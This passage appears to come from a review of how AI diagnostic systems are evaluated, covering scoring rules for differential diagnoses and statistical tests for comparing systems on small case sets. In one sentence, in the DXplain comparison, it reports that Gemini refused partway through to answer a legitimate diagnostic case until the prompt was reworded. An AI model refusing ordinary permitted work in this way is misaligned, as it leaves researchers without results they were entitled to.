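| Small model trained on similar records | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Clinician (1,000 patients) | 2.6 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Claude leads on recall, and the small model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, leads on F1. (Li and colleagues write that the clinician had the highest recall, but both frontier models have higher recall in their own table.) The published numbers work out to about 1.2 supported diagnoses per patient. A list of 5.8 entries could then reach a precision of only about 0.2 even if it missed nothing, and Claude's 0.17 is close to that limit. Claude's F1 is low almost entirely because its list is long.

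It is doubtful that Claude deserves that penalty. The reference answers are the diagnoses the hospital billed for, so a disease that a doctor rightly considered and then ruled out counts as an error. The experienced clinician lost precision in the same way and had a much lower F1 than a model with only four billion parameters. Li and colleagues accept this and describe the mismatch in length as a property of the evaluation. They do not conclude that broad lists are clinically wrong.

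*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a scoring compromise that leaves room for a normal differential diagnosis but still discourages padding. If the reference list has N diagnoses, only the system's N best entries count, and a partly correct entry earns half a point. The system then loses one point for each entry beyond 10 or 2N, whichever is larger. With five reference diagnoses, ten entries carry no penalty, but a 12-entry list that includes all five earns 5 − 2 = 3 points out of 5. The threshold is arbitrary, and a system can still add nonsense entries up to it without penalty.

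### Scoring against an expert's list

In published conferences, the discussant explains which diseases are worth considering, which provides a longer reference list than the final diagnosis alone. In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) built such lists for the 302 conferences that McDuff and colleagues had used to test AMIE. For each case, they combined the published differential with the final diagnosis and translated both into concepts from the Unified Medical Language System, a vocabulary that groups different names for the same disease. The resulting lists contain 2 to 19 concepts, with a median of 8.

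A model could give at most seven diagnoses per attempt and had to look up the concept for each one, so coding errors counted against it. Precision is the share of its concepts that appear in the target. Recall is the share of the target's concepts that it finds, which Le Bronnec and Yokota pooled over five attempts.

The study tested four models at three temperatures (a setting that controls randomness), with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 24 configurations. None of the five configurations with the highest precision on a single attempt was among the five with the highest recall over five attempts. In a separate run of eight configurations at one temperature, GLM-4.7 with reasoning had the highest precision (0.264) and the lowest recall (0.298), while Qwen3.6-27B without reasoning had the lowest precision (0.195) and the highest recall (0.354).

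Some of this disagreement comes from comparing one attempt with five. Repeated attempts help a model cover more of the target if its answers vary, but add little if it gives nearly the same good list every time. Variety alone doesn't ensure better coverage, though. When Le Bronnec and Yokota showed models their earlier lists and asked for a substantively different one, recall fell in seven of the eight configurations.

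Recall of this kind is quite different from top-k accuracy because it mostly measures resemblance to one discussant. With a target of eight concepts, a list that names only the final diagnosis scores one-eighth, while a list that names the other seven but not the final diagnosis scores seven-eighths. A plausible disease that the discussant didn't mention adds nothing to the score.

McDuff and colleagues had specialists rate whole lists for appropriateness and comprehensiveness. An appropriate list contains diseases that fit the patient, and a comprehensive one doesn't leave out reasonable candidates. The specialists can credit a good alternative that no published list contains. Because they rate the two qualities separately, a long list can score well for comprehensiveness and still score poorly for including diseases that don't fit. But the ratings depend on the specialists' opinions, so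 another panel might score the same lists differently.

### Partial credit for related diseases

*H-DDx*, which translates diagnoses into ICD-10 codes, uses the tree of codes to score near misses. Lim and colleagues add to each diagnosis all the groups above it in the tree, up to the chapter. If R is the expanded set for a patient's reference list and S is the expanded set for the system's list, then for that patient

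$$\text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap S|}{|R|}$$

Bars around a set denote its number of members, and R ∩ S is the set of members that R and S share. Lim and colleagues compute the mean precision and the mean recall over all patients. The final score, HDF1, is the harmonic mean of these two values.

If a patient's only reference diagnosis is influenza (J11.1), the expanded reference set has four members: the code, its category (J11), the section for influenza and pneumonia, and the chapter for respiratory diseases. If a system lists an upper respiratory infection (J06.9) and pneumonia (J18.9), its expanded set has seven members, because the two diagnoses share a chapter. Two of the seven, the chapter and the influenza and pneumonia section, are also in the reference set, so precision is 2/7, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.36. A list containing only migraine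 would have an F1 of 0. Top-k accuracy would be 0 for both lists.

Lim and colleagues compared 22 models by both top-5 accuracy and HDF1. MediPhi, a medical version of Microsoft's small Phi model, ranked 20th by top-5 accuracy (66.6%) and second by HDF1 (0.353). They conclude that ordinary accuracy undervalues specialized models, which often choose the right kind of disease without naming the exact one.

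This conclusion is tentative because HDF1 differs from top-5 accuracy in two ways at once. Top-5 accuracy checks for one correct diagnosis, but HDF1 compares the model's list with a whole reference differential, so MediPhi may have risen partly because it matched more of the other diseases in that differential. The HDF1 scores are also close together, from 0.289 to 0.367, while top-5 accuracy ranges from 61% to 84%. If MediPhi had scored 0.01 lower on HDF1, it would have been sixth. MedGemma, Google's medical model, moved up only one place, so the benefit doesn't extend to medical models in general.

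### Diseases a doctor must not miss

In an emergency, leaving out a heart attack is far worse than leaving out a harmless rash. One way to measure dangerous omissions is to have physicians decide in advance which diseases a safe list must include for each patient, then calculate the share of those diseases that a system names.

Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses that o1-preview listed for teaching cases from NEJM Healer, a series of virtual patients. They gave the model only the information available at triage. The cannot-miss diagnoses came from an earlier study, and three internists had verified them. Two of the 20 cases had no such diagnoses, which left 18. The median share that o1-preview included was 0.92 (interquartile range 0.62 to 1.0), which was not significantly higher than the shares for GPT-4, attending physicians or residents.

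On the same 20 cases, o1-preview received full marks for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, against 28 of 80 for the attending physicians, but it had no clear lead on the measure closest to patient safety. That comparison used 18 cases and had a wide spread, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

A system can also get a perfect cannot-miss score by listing every dangerous disease for every patient, so false alarms need to be counted too. Li and colleagues do this for six conditions: heart attack, sepsis, bleeding in the skull, pulmonary embolism, stroke and gastrointestinal bleeding. The clinician caught 78% of the recorded cases, and 44% of the clinician's warnings were right. Claude caught 85%, but in a sample of 200 patients it raised a warning for 46, while the hospital had recorded only 14 such cases.

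The small model with the highest F1 was right in 78% of its warnings but caught only 54% of the recorded emergencies. An evaluator who looked only at F1 would have chosen it despite those misses. Many of the missed diagnoses were ones that the record did not yet confirm on admission. The model caught 85% of the emergencies that the record clearly supported, more than any other system, but doctors often have to act on these conditions before they are confirmed.

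### How 21 models could name the disease and fail the differential

In April 2026, Rao, Esmail and colleagues reported a result in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* that seems to undermine top-k accuracy altogether. They tested 21 language models on 29 invented patients from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case came in steps, with select-all-that-apply questions about the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis and treatment. According to Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

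The second figure depends heavily on what counts as failure. Rao and colleagues gave full credit only if the model chose every correct option and no incorrect one, and the failure rate is the share of questions without full credit. If four of six listed diseases are correct, a model that picks those four and one more fails, as does a model that picks none of the four.

The first figure seems to come from a different scoring rule. HealthDay (2026) reports failure rates above 0.80 for the differential in all models, and below 0.40 for the final diagnosis. If every model succeeded on the final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, 0.40 would be an odd limit to report. The newsletter Peter Attia MD reports scores on the more lenient measure, which gives partial credit, of about 75% for the differential and 85% to 95% for final diagnosis and management. The paper's regression puts the gap between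 differential and final-diagnosis questions at about 21 points on that measure.

| Scoring rule | Differential | Final diagnosis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | about 75% | roughly 90% or more | about 21 points |
| All or nothing | under 20% | over 60% | over 40 points |
| As in the press release | under 20% | over 90% | over 70 points |

The strict rule can widen a gap between scores. Suppose a model judges each option correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others. On a question with six options, it gets them all right 0.75⁶ = 18% of the time and fails 82% of the time. If it judges 90% of options correctly on a final-diagnosis question with four options, it fails 34% of the time. The 15-point difference per option becomes a 48-point difference per question, partly because one question has more options. The numbers of options are invented, and errors on real questions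 are probably not independent, but the results are close to the published failure rates.

*EarlyDx* shows the same effect with real records. GPT-5.5 and Claude found about 80% of the supported diagnoses, but models without special training matched the full recorded set in less than 4% of encounters.

The scoring rule therefore explains much of the headline gap, but not all of it, because models also did worse on the differential under partial credit. That may reflect weaker reasoning, or just that they had less information at that earlier point in the case. Rao and colleagues argue that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". Their failure rate can't establish this, because it counts choosing too few diseases and choosing too many as the same failure. In *EarlyDx*, the frontier models erred by listing too many. Rao and colleagues also didn't have physicians answer the same questions,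 so their study can't show whether failing 80% of them is unusual.

Rao and colleagues also combined the five types of question into a single score, PrIME-LLM. They plotted a model's accuracy on each type along one of five equally spaced axes, joined the points, and divided the area of this shape by the area for a perfect model. In terms of the accuracies a₁ to a₅, taken in order around the plot, this is

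$$\text{PrIME-LLM} = \frac{a_1a_2 + a_2a_3 + a_3a_4 + a_4a_5 + a_5a_1}{5}$$

The argument for PrIME-LLM is that it penalizes uneven performance and separates models better than average accuracy does. Its scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, while average accuracy ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90. But the formula multiplies accuracies together, so a model with the same accuracy a on every task scores a². Squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, a wider spread without any unevenness. The two measures rank the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98), so PrIME-LLM adds little information about which model is better.

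### Judging a list by what doctors learned later

A more basic objection to top-k accuracy is that the final diagnosis comes from later tests, so a sound list made before those tests may not contain it. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) propose that raters judge a differential on what was known when the doctor had to decide, regardless of the diagnosis confirmed later.

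Suppose 1,000 patients have the same early symptoms. Ten common diseases account for 950 of them, with the tenth accounting for 20, and a rare disease accounts for 2. A system that lists the ten common diseases will include the correct diagnosis for 950 patients. If it replaces the tenth with the rare one, it will include the correct diagnosis for only 932. But if a journal publishes one of the two rare cases, a test on that case will count only the second list as correct, even though it is right for fewer patients.

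Over many ordinary patients, a system with better lists would have more hits. That doesn't hold for the NEJM conferences, where editors favour unusual diseases. Top-k accuracy on these cases therefore rewards a system for ranking rare diseases higher than their frequency justifies. A system tuned to do well on them could be worse for a typical patient, and the score would not show it.

The main reply is that the final diagnosis is the only part of the answer that doesn't depend on raters' opinions. Judges may disagree about whether an entry matches it, but a biopsy usually settles what the patient had. Every alternative in this section that scores the rest of the list relies on what a discussant, a panel of specialists or a teaching case's author thinks a good list contains. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether raters using their rubric agree with one another. Raters who know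 the final diagnosis may also find it hard to ignore, so anyone using such ratings should collect them before revealing it.

This reply justifies keeping the final diagnosis as the main target, but it doesn't remove the bias toward rare diseases. The objection is weaker when the presentation contains enough clues for a specialist to work out the answer, as in many conferences, than when the diagnosis depends on a result omitted from the text.

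A measure that needed no raters and no final diagnosis would avoid both problems, and Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tested a candidate. They gave the opening part of a case report to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and measured how predictable each proposed diagnosis was as the next words. For a diagnosis d of N tokens (words or parts of words) x₁ to x_N, following case text c, conditional perplexity is

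$$\text{PPL}(d \mid c) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P(x_j \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})\right)$$

A value of 40 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely ones. Lower values mean the diagnosis was easier to predict from the text.

Hirosawa and colleagues scored 11,698 diagnoses that three older chatbots had proposed for 392 case reports. The median perplexity was 43 for correct diagnoses and 133 for wrong ones. But the two groups overlap so much that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis has a lower perplexity than a randomly chosen wrong one only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance.

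Within a single list, the signal was too weak to be useful. The correct diagnosis had the lowest perplexity in about a quarter of the lists that contained it. GPT-4's own ordering did much better, putting the correct diagnosis first in 214 of its 340 such lists, or 63%. Sorting those lists by perplexity would have put it first in only 82, cutting GPT-4's top-1 accuracy over all 392 cases from 55% to 21%. Hindsight also affects the measure, because the people who wrote the case reports already knew the diagnosis. A common disease name can score well because its words are familiar. Hirosawa and colleagues also note that many of the "wrong" entries were diseases a doctor would reasonably consider.

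## Comparing two systems on the same small set of cases

Every score in the previous sections is an average over a particular set of cases, and a different set would have given a different score. Most of the sets contain between 20 and 150 cases, so few that chance alone can produce many of the gaps that studies report between systems. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much each score could vary with the choice of cases and whether the gap between two systems is larger than chance would explain.

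### The uncertainty of one score

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true scores that are compatible with an observed one. The true score is the share of hits the system would get on an unlimited supply of similar cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats benchmark questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection. For conference cases, that collection is the cases from other conferences of the same kind. The interval doesn't account for how those cases differ from the cases of ordinary patients.

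The Wilson method works well for small sets. If a system gets a share p̂ of n cases right, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

This interval includes every possible true score within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one random set of cases to another. For GPT-4's 45 hits in 70 conferences, the formula gives 63.5% plus or minus 11 points.

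| Result | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 112 of 143 conferences | 78.3% | 70.9% to 84.3% |
| GPT-4, 45 of 70 conferences | 64.3% | 52.6% to 74.5% |
| DXplain, 26 of 36 unpublished cases | 72.2% | 56.0% to 84.2% |
| System A in the 20-case example, 12 of 20 | 60.0% | 38.7% to 78.1% |

A simpler formula, p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives similar results in the middle of the range but fails near 0% and 100%. If a system got all 36 cases right, the simple interval would have no width, while Wilson's would run from 90% to 100%. Many evaluators use the Clopper-Pearson (exact binomial) interval, which is usually slightly wider than Wilson's. Brodeur and colleagues, for example, give 70.7% to 84.8% for o1-preview's 112 hits.

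The width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many.

### DXplain against two language models

Feldman and colleagues' study of DXplain shows how these uncertainties affect a comparison. They compared the diagnosis generator, which has more than 2,680 disease profiles, with ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 on the 36 unpublished cases. Three academic medical centres had written the cases from real patients and removed any finding that made the answer obvious. DXplain's developers had owned the cases for more than 20 years but had never used them to build the program.

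The language models received the text of each case. Halfway through, Gemini replied that it was only a language model and could not answer, so Feldman and colleagues reworded its prompt.

DXplain can't process free text, so people had to convert the cases into terms it accepts. Six physicians from outside the DXplain team marked up the case texts, three to a case, without knowing the diagnoses. Each physician marked all the clinical findings and, separately, the ones that seemed relevant to the diagnosis. Two members of the DXplain team, who also did not know the diagnoses, kept the findings that at least two of the three physicians had marked and matched them to the program's vocabulary. The physicians agreed well on what counted as a finding but poorly on what was relevant. In a sample of cases, half of the findings marked as relevant were marked by only one physician, so DXplain did not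 receive them in the "relevant findings" version of the cases.

Feldman and colleagues tested DXplain on four versions of each case (all findings or only the relevant ones, each with and without laboratory results) and the language models on two (with and without laboratory results). They counted a hit if the final diagnosis was among the first 25 diagnoses listed.

| System and input | With laboratory results: first 25 | First 5 | Without: first 25 | First 5 |
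|---|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain, all findings | 26 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| DXplain, relevant findings | 23 | 14 | 18 | 10 |
| ChatGPT-4, case text | 23 | 13 | 15 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5, case text | 21 | 8 | 14 | 10 |

With all findings and laboratory results, DXplain led ChatGPT-4 by three cases (p = 0.36) and Gemini by five (p = 0.19). A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equally good. Without laboratory results, the p-values were 0.09 and 0.08. None of these differences was significant by the usual standard of p < 0.05.

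DXplain's lead over ChatGPT-4 also depended on the input. With only the relevant findings, which is how Feldman and colleagues say doctors use the program now, the two systems tied at 23. DXplain benefited from physicians picking the findings out of the story, but it received laboratory values only as high, low or normal, while the language models received the numbers.

The publicity was much less cautious. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that owns DXplain, headed its press release "Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease". The release mentions the lack of statistical significance once, at the end of a sentence about the results without laboratory data. The trade publication Becker's Hospital Review repeated the claim in *Traditional AI better at diagnosis*. DXplain did find more of these 36 diagnoses, but 36 cases can't support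 the headlines' claims about diagnosing disease in general.

### Why the same cases need a paired test

Feldman and colleagues also report how often each system found a diagnosis that another had missed. They pooled the versions, so a system got credit for a case if it listed the diagnosis in any of them. DXplain had four chances per case and ChatGPT-4 had two, which favours DXplain. The pooled results for the two are:

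| | ChatGPT-4 right | ChatGPT-4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **DXplain right** | 20 | 7 |
| **DXplain wrong** | 4 | 5 |

DXplain got 27 cases right and ChatGPT-4 got 24. Both got the same 20 right and the same 5 wrong, so only the other 11 cases, which one system got right and the other got wrong, can show which is better. These are called discordant pairs.

A test that compares only the totals treats the two systems as if they were tested on different patients, so it allows for the chance that one got easier cases. A paired test avoids this by comparing the systems case by case. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance of the gap (the square of its standard error) by twice the covariance of the two systems' results, which is positive when they tend to miss the same cases. For the table above, pairing cuts the standard error of the gap from 10.8 points to 9.2.

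The usual paired test for hits and misses is McNemar's test. If the two systems are equally good, each discordant case is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 11 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 4:

$$p = 2\sum_{j=0}^{4}\binom{11}{j}\left(\frac12\right)^{11} = 2\times\frac{1+11+55+165+330}{2048} = 0.55$$

Two equally good systems would produce a split this uneven more than half the time.

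Feldman and colleagues report using Fisher's exact test to compare the proportions, but that test is for two separate groups and ignores pairing. The statistics guide *Operating with Data* recommends McNemar's test when the same patients undergo two diagnostic methods. However, the p-value of 0.36 that Feldman and colleagues printed doesn't seem to come from Fisher's test, which gives 0.61 for 26 and 23 hits out of 36. A paired regression of the type they used for the first five entries gives 0.36 if the discordant cases split 7 to 4 in that version too, so they may have used a paired method and described it wrongly. Neither p-value is statistically significant, so the conclusion is the same.

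Totals alone can sometimes rule out a significant result. If a study reports 26 and 23 hits on the same 36 cases, the discordant cases must split 3 to 0, 4 to 1, 5 to 2 and so on. The 3 to 0 split gives the lowest exact p-value, which is 0.25. When the gap is larger, readers also need the number of discordant cases, which few studies publish.

### Which version of McNemar's test to use

The calculation above is the exact version of the test. It can only give certain p-values because the discordant cases split in whole numbers, which makes it too cautious with small sets. With 11 discordant cases, a 9 to 2 split gives p = 0.065, so only a split of 10 to 1 or better is significant.

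Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in at most 5% of such studies. The exact version averaged 2.0%, so it also misses real differences too often. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. It averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. With this version, a 9-to-2 split is significant (p = 0.039). To detect a gap of 15 percentage points with 80% probability, the exact test needed 113 cases on average and the mid-p test needed 104.

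The free program *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which compares language models, offers the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and a chi-squared test with a continuity correction for 25 or more. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both tests in any situation.

### A gap that 70 cases could detect

On the 70 conferences that both models diagnosed, o1-preview had 62 exact or very close hits (88.6%) and GPT-4 had 51 (72.9%). Brodeur and colleagues compared these results with McNemar's test and got p = 0.015.

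The paper doesn't report the discordant pairs for this comparison. The *Science* version reports that the two models did equally well on 48 cases, o1-preview did better on 17 and GPT-4 did better on 5. These counts probably compare full Bond scores, because the difference between 17 and 5 is 12 and o1-preview had only 11 more hits. A list that scored 5 instead of 4 would count as better without adding a hit. For the hits themselves, a split of 14 to 3 fits both the totals and the p-value, if the test used the default continuity correction in R, the software used for the analysis.

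| Version of the test | DXplain and ChatGPT-4 (7 to 4) | o1-preview and GPT-4 (14 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar, exact | 0.55 | 0.013 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.39 | 0.008 |
| McNemar, chi-squared with correction | 0.55 | 0.015 |
| McNemar, chi-squared without correction | 0.37 | 0.008 |
| Fisher's exact test (unpaired) | 0.60 | 0.031 |

The choice of test does not change either conclusion at the 5% level, although the unpaired test gives the weakest evidence in both columns. The two studies differ in how the cases split between the systems. The 95% interval for o1-preview's lead runs from about 5 to 27 percentage points, while the interval for DXplain's lead over ChatGPT-4 runs from about −10 to 26.

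The low p-value means o1-preview's lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of cases, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. GPT-4's scores came from the earlier study by Kanjee and colleagues, so the physicians who scored o1-preview's lists may have applied the Bond scale a little differently the second time. All 70 cases were also published before o1-preview's training cutoff, so leakage could have helped it.

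### How many cases a comparison needs

An evaluator can estimate in advance how many cases it takes to detect a gap in accuracy of a given size. Suppose each case scores +1 if only the first system is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the gap in accuracy between the systems. Let δ be the true gap and ψ the share of cases on which the systems disagree.

If the systems were equally good, the average over n cases would have a standard error of √(ψ/n), so the test detects a difference when the average is more than 1.96 times this far from zero. With a true gap of δ, the standard error is slightly smaller, √((ψ − δ²)/n). For the average to pass the threshold in 80% of studies, δ must exceed the threshold by 0.84 of these standard errors:

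$$\delta = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\psi}{n}} + 0.84\sqrt{\frac{\psi-\delta^2}{n}}$$

Solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The pooled DXplain results had 11 discordant cases in 36 (ψ = 0.306) and a gap of 3 in 36 (δ = 0.083). If those are the true values, the formula gives a required sample of 343 cases. A slightly different formula, which *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* takes from the statistician Miettinen, gives 339. Both numbers are rough because ψ and δ come from only 36 cases. Rounding δ down to 0.08 raises the required sample to about 370.

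Either way, detecting a gap of this size takes nearly all of the 377 suitable conferences that Buckley and colleagues collected from a decade. Feldman and colleagues had 36, which gave them about a 14% chance of detecting it.

The same formula gives the smallest true gap that a set can detect with 80% probability. The table assumes that the two systems disagree on 31% of cases.

| Cases | Smallest detectable gap | In cases |
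|---|---|---|
| 36 | 25 points | 9 |
| 70 | 18 points | 13 |
| 143 | 13 points | 18 or 19 |
| 377 | 8 points | 30 |

For 20 cases, the formula gives a gap of 33 points, which is impossible because the gap can't be larger than the share of cases on which the systems disagree. So a 20-case test would often fail to find a significant difference even if every disagreement favoured the same system.

Comparing two systems takes fewer cases when they disagree less often. If they disagreed on 15% of cases, as two versions of the same model might, about 180 cases would be enough to detect an 8-point gap. The evaluator usually doesn't know the disagreement rate ψ in advance but can estimate it from a pilot run or from earlier results on the same cases.

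Small studies also exaggerate the gaps they detect. Suppose the true gap is 8 points and a 36-case study finds 11 discordant cases. The result is significant on the mid-p test only if the split is 9 to 2 or more, a gap of at least 7 cases, or 19 points. Any significant gap in that study would therefore be more than twice the true gap. This is a reason to distrust a large difference on a few dozen cases, even with a p-value below 0.05.

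### A non-significant difference and equality

The interval for DXplain's lead over ChatGPT-4 includes zero, but it also includes 26 points, which would be a very large difference to a doctor choosing between them. So the high p-value doesn't show that the two systems perform equally well, and the results don't show that DXplain is better either.

Bridges and colleagues avoid this mistake in their comparison of Isabel Pro and ChatGPT-4. They note that 201 cases were too few to establish that the two systems are equivalent, and they don't claim that they are.

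To show that two systems are about as good as each other, an evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter and then show that the true gap is probably smaller. Researchers call this limit the margin. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, the protocol for a trial of ways to detect tooth decay, uses a margin of 5 percentage points and a one-sided test at the 5% level. If two diagnostic systems were truly equal and disagreed on 31% of cases, showing with 80% probability that one is no more than 5 points worse would take

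$$n = \frac{(1.64+0.84)^2\times 0.31}{0.05^2}\approx 770$$

An evaluator with 70 cases can't show that two systems' top-k accuracies are equal to within 5 percentage points, so the most useful result to publish is the difference between them with its confidence interval.

### Running the same system again

Language models can list different diagnoses each time they run on the same case, so part of any gap between two systems may come from variation between runs. Bridges and colleagues measured this variation by giving ChatGPT-4 the same prompt five times for each of their 201 cases. The prompt asked the model to imagine two experts agreeing on a differential diagnosis.

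The top-10 accuracies were 0.720, 0.691, 0.711, 0.711 and 0.721, so the highest and lowest differed by about six cases. Results for individual cases were much less stable. In each later run, the rank of the correct diagnosis differed from the first run in about 60% of cases, with roughly as many improvements as declines. In some cases it moved by 49 places. Because a missing diagnosis counted as rank 50, ChatGPT-4 must have put the correct diagnosis first in one run and left it out in another.

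Accuracy hardly changed between runs because gains and losses cancelled out, but a doctor asking about one patient doesn't benefit from this. Two runs of the same model would also produce discordant cases, so when an evaluator runs two different models once each, some of their disagreements are run-to-run noise, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

Averaging several runs per case reduces this noise, but only up to a point. Let x_i be the system's long-run hit rate on case i, and suppose that the evaluator runs each of n cases K times. Miller splits the variance of the score into two parts:

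$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x)+\frac{\text{average of } x_i(1-x_i)}{K}\right)$$

The variance of a system's measured accuracy has two parts. One comes from the choice of cases, some of which are harder than others. The other comes from the randomness of the system's answers, and only this part shrinks as K, the number of runs per case, grows. If the cases' hit rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per case would cut the variance by a third compared with a single run, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds.

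*Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers* (Litwin and Parente, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten times on each of 20 NEJM case challenges, in which readers choose a diagnosis from six options. Claude was right every time on nine cases, wrong every time on ten, and right nine times out of ten on the remaining case, for an overall score of 99 out of 200 (49.5%).

Based on these counts, about 98% of the variance comes from differences between cases, so repeating the runs could remove only the other 2%. The interval would be about 43% to 56% if the evaluator treated the 200 answers as independent, but treating the 20 cases as the sample gives about 27% to 72%, more than three times as wide. Litwin and Parente used a regression that allows for correlation between answers to the same case. They found that Claude did better than the journal's readers, with an odds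 ratio of 2.79, but the interval was wide, from 1.09 to 7.01.

Repeated runs probably help more when a model writes an open list than when it chooses from six options, since ChatGPT-4's ranks changed so often. They can also help more in a paired comparison than for a single score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which covers more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, finds that once results are paired, run-to-run noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty because both models answer the same questions, but it can't remove the randomness in each model's answers.

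An evaluator can decide how many runs to do per case by first running each system a few times on a sample of cases. If each system is nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a given case, extra runs add little. If a system gets many cases right on some runs and wrong on others, five or ten runs per case could let the comparison detect noticeably smaller gaps. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

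### Resampling by case

McNemar's test needs a single hit or miss from each system on each case, so it doesn't fit averages over several runs or scores such as mean reciprocal rank. The bootstrap does, provided the evaluator resamples whole cases:

1. Draw n cases at random from the n in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each case drawn, keep every run of both systems together.
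3. Calculate the gap between the two systems on this new set.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

The second step keeps the comparison paired and prevents repeated runs from counting as extra patients. Resampling individual answers instead would give an interval that is too narrow. Miller found the same problem in other tests with groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

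To get a p-value, the evaluator can take the difference between the two systems' average results on each case and randomly flip its sign, as if swapping the systems' names. Repeating this many times shows how large a gap arises when the names don't matter. Chandrahas's program includes this test and, for 12 cases or fewer, tries every combination of signs.

Lopez and colleagues tested the effect of a doctor's suggestions with a regression that accounts for repeated runs by giving each case its own level of difficulty. But they apparently calculated the Wilson intervals in their charts from all 1,220 runs (20 on each of 61 cases) as if they were independent. For GPT-5's 82.5%, 1,220 independent runs would give an interval of about 80% to 85%, while 61 would give about 71% to 90%. The right interval is somewhere between the two, and closer to the second if the runs on each case tend to agree.

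Their regression may also understate the uncertainty in the effect of the suggestions, because it assumes that a misleading doctor lowers the odds of a hit by the same factor in every case. Bad advice could easily change a model's answer for one patient and not for another. A bootstrap over cases doesn't need that assumption.

### Testing many models, prompts and values of k

Each extra comparison is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. Nine models make 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce an average of 1.8 significant differences.

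Holm's method is a common correction. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is not below 0.05. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Chandrahas applied it to nine language models' published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 points. The smallest corrected p-value among these three was 0.065. Dividing by three gives an original p-value of about 0.022, so at least one of these gaps would have been significant without the correction. Chandrahas had only the total scores and so had to use an unpaired test. A paired test might find more of the gaps significant.

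A test with 14,042 questions can't separate some neighbouring models, so a ranking based on 377 conferences, or on 36, will contain many ties.

Holm's method becomes strict when there are many comparisons. Lopez and colleagues instead used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It suits a survey of many models, where one false alarm among several true findings does little harm. They found that misleading suggestions made 14 of 21 model versions significantly less likely to include the final diagnosis. At a 5% rate, fewer than one of those 14 results should be a false alarm on average.

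Trying several prompts and reporting the best one causes a similar problem, even without a significance test. Bridges and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 to imagine a panel of two to ten experts, or a panel whose size it chose. Top-10 accuracy ranged from 0.63 to 0.72, and they concluded that a panel of two was best and that larger panels hamper accuracy. But panels of three, four and seven scored 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71, which is within the range of five runs of the same two-expert prompt, so the data can't show that two is better than these sizes.

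The best of ten scores is also likely to be too high. The five identical runs had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If all ten panel sizes were equally good, the highest score would be about 1.5 standard deviations, or nearly 2 points, above the true value by luck. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of cases and reporting its score on another. Kanjee and colleagues did so with their seven trial cases from 2023.

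Using several values of k or several measures also adds comparisons. Feldman and colleagues report 12 uncorrected p-values for DXplain against the two language models, covering three measures with and without laboratory results. The lowest was 0.08, so no correction was necessary. If the lowest had been 0.03, it would have been weak evidence, because Holm's method would have required it to be below about 0.004.

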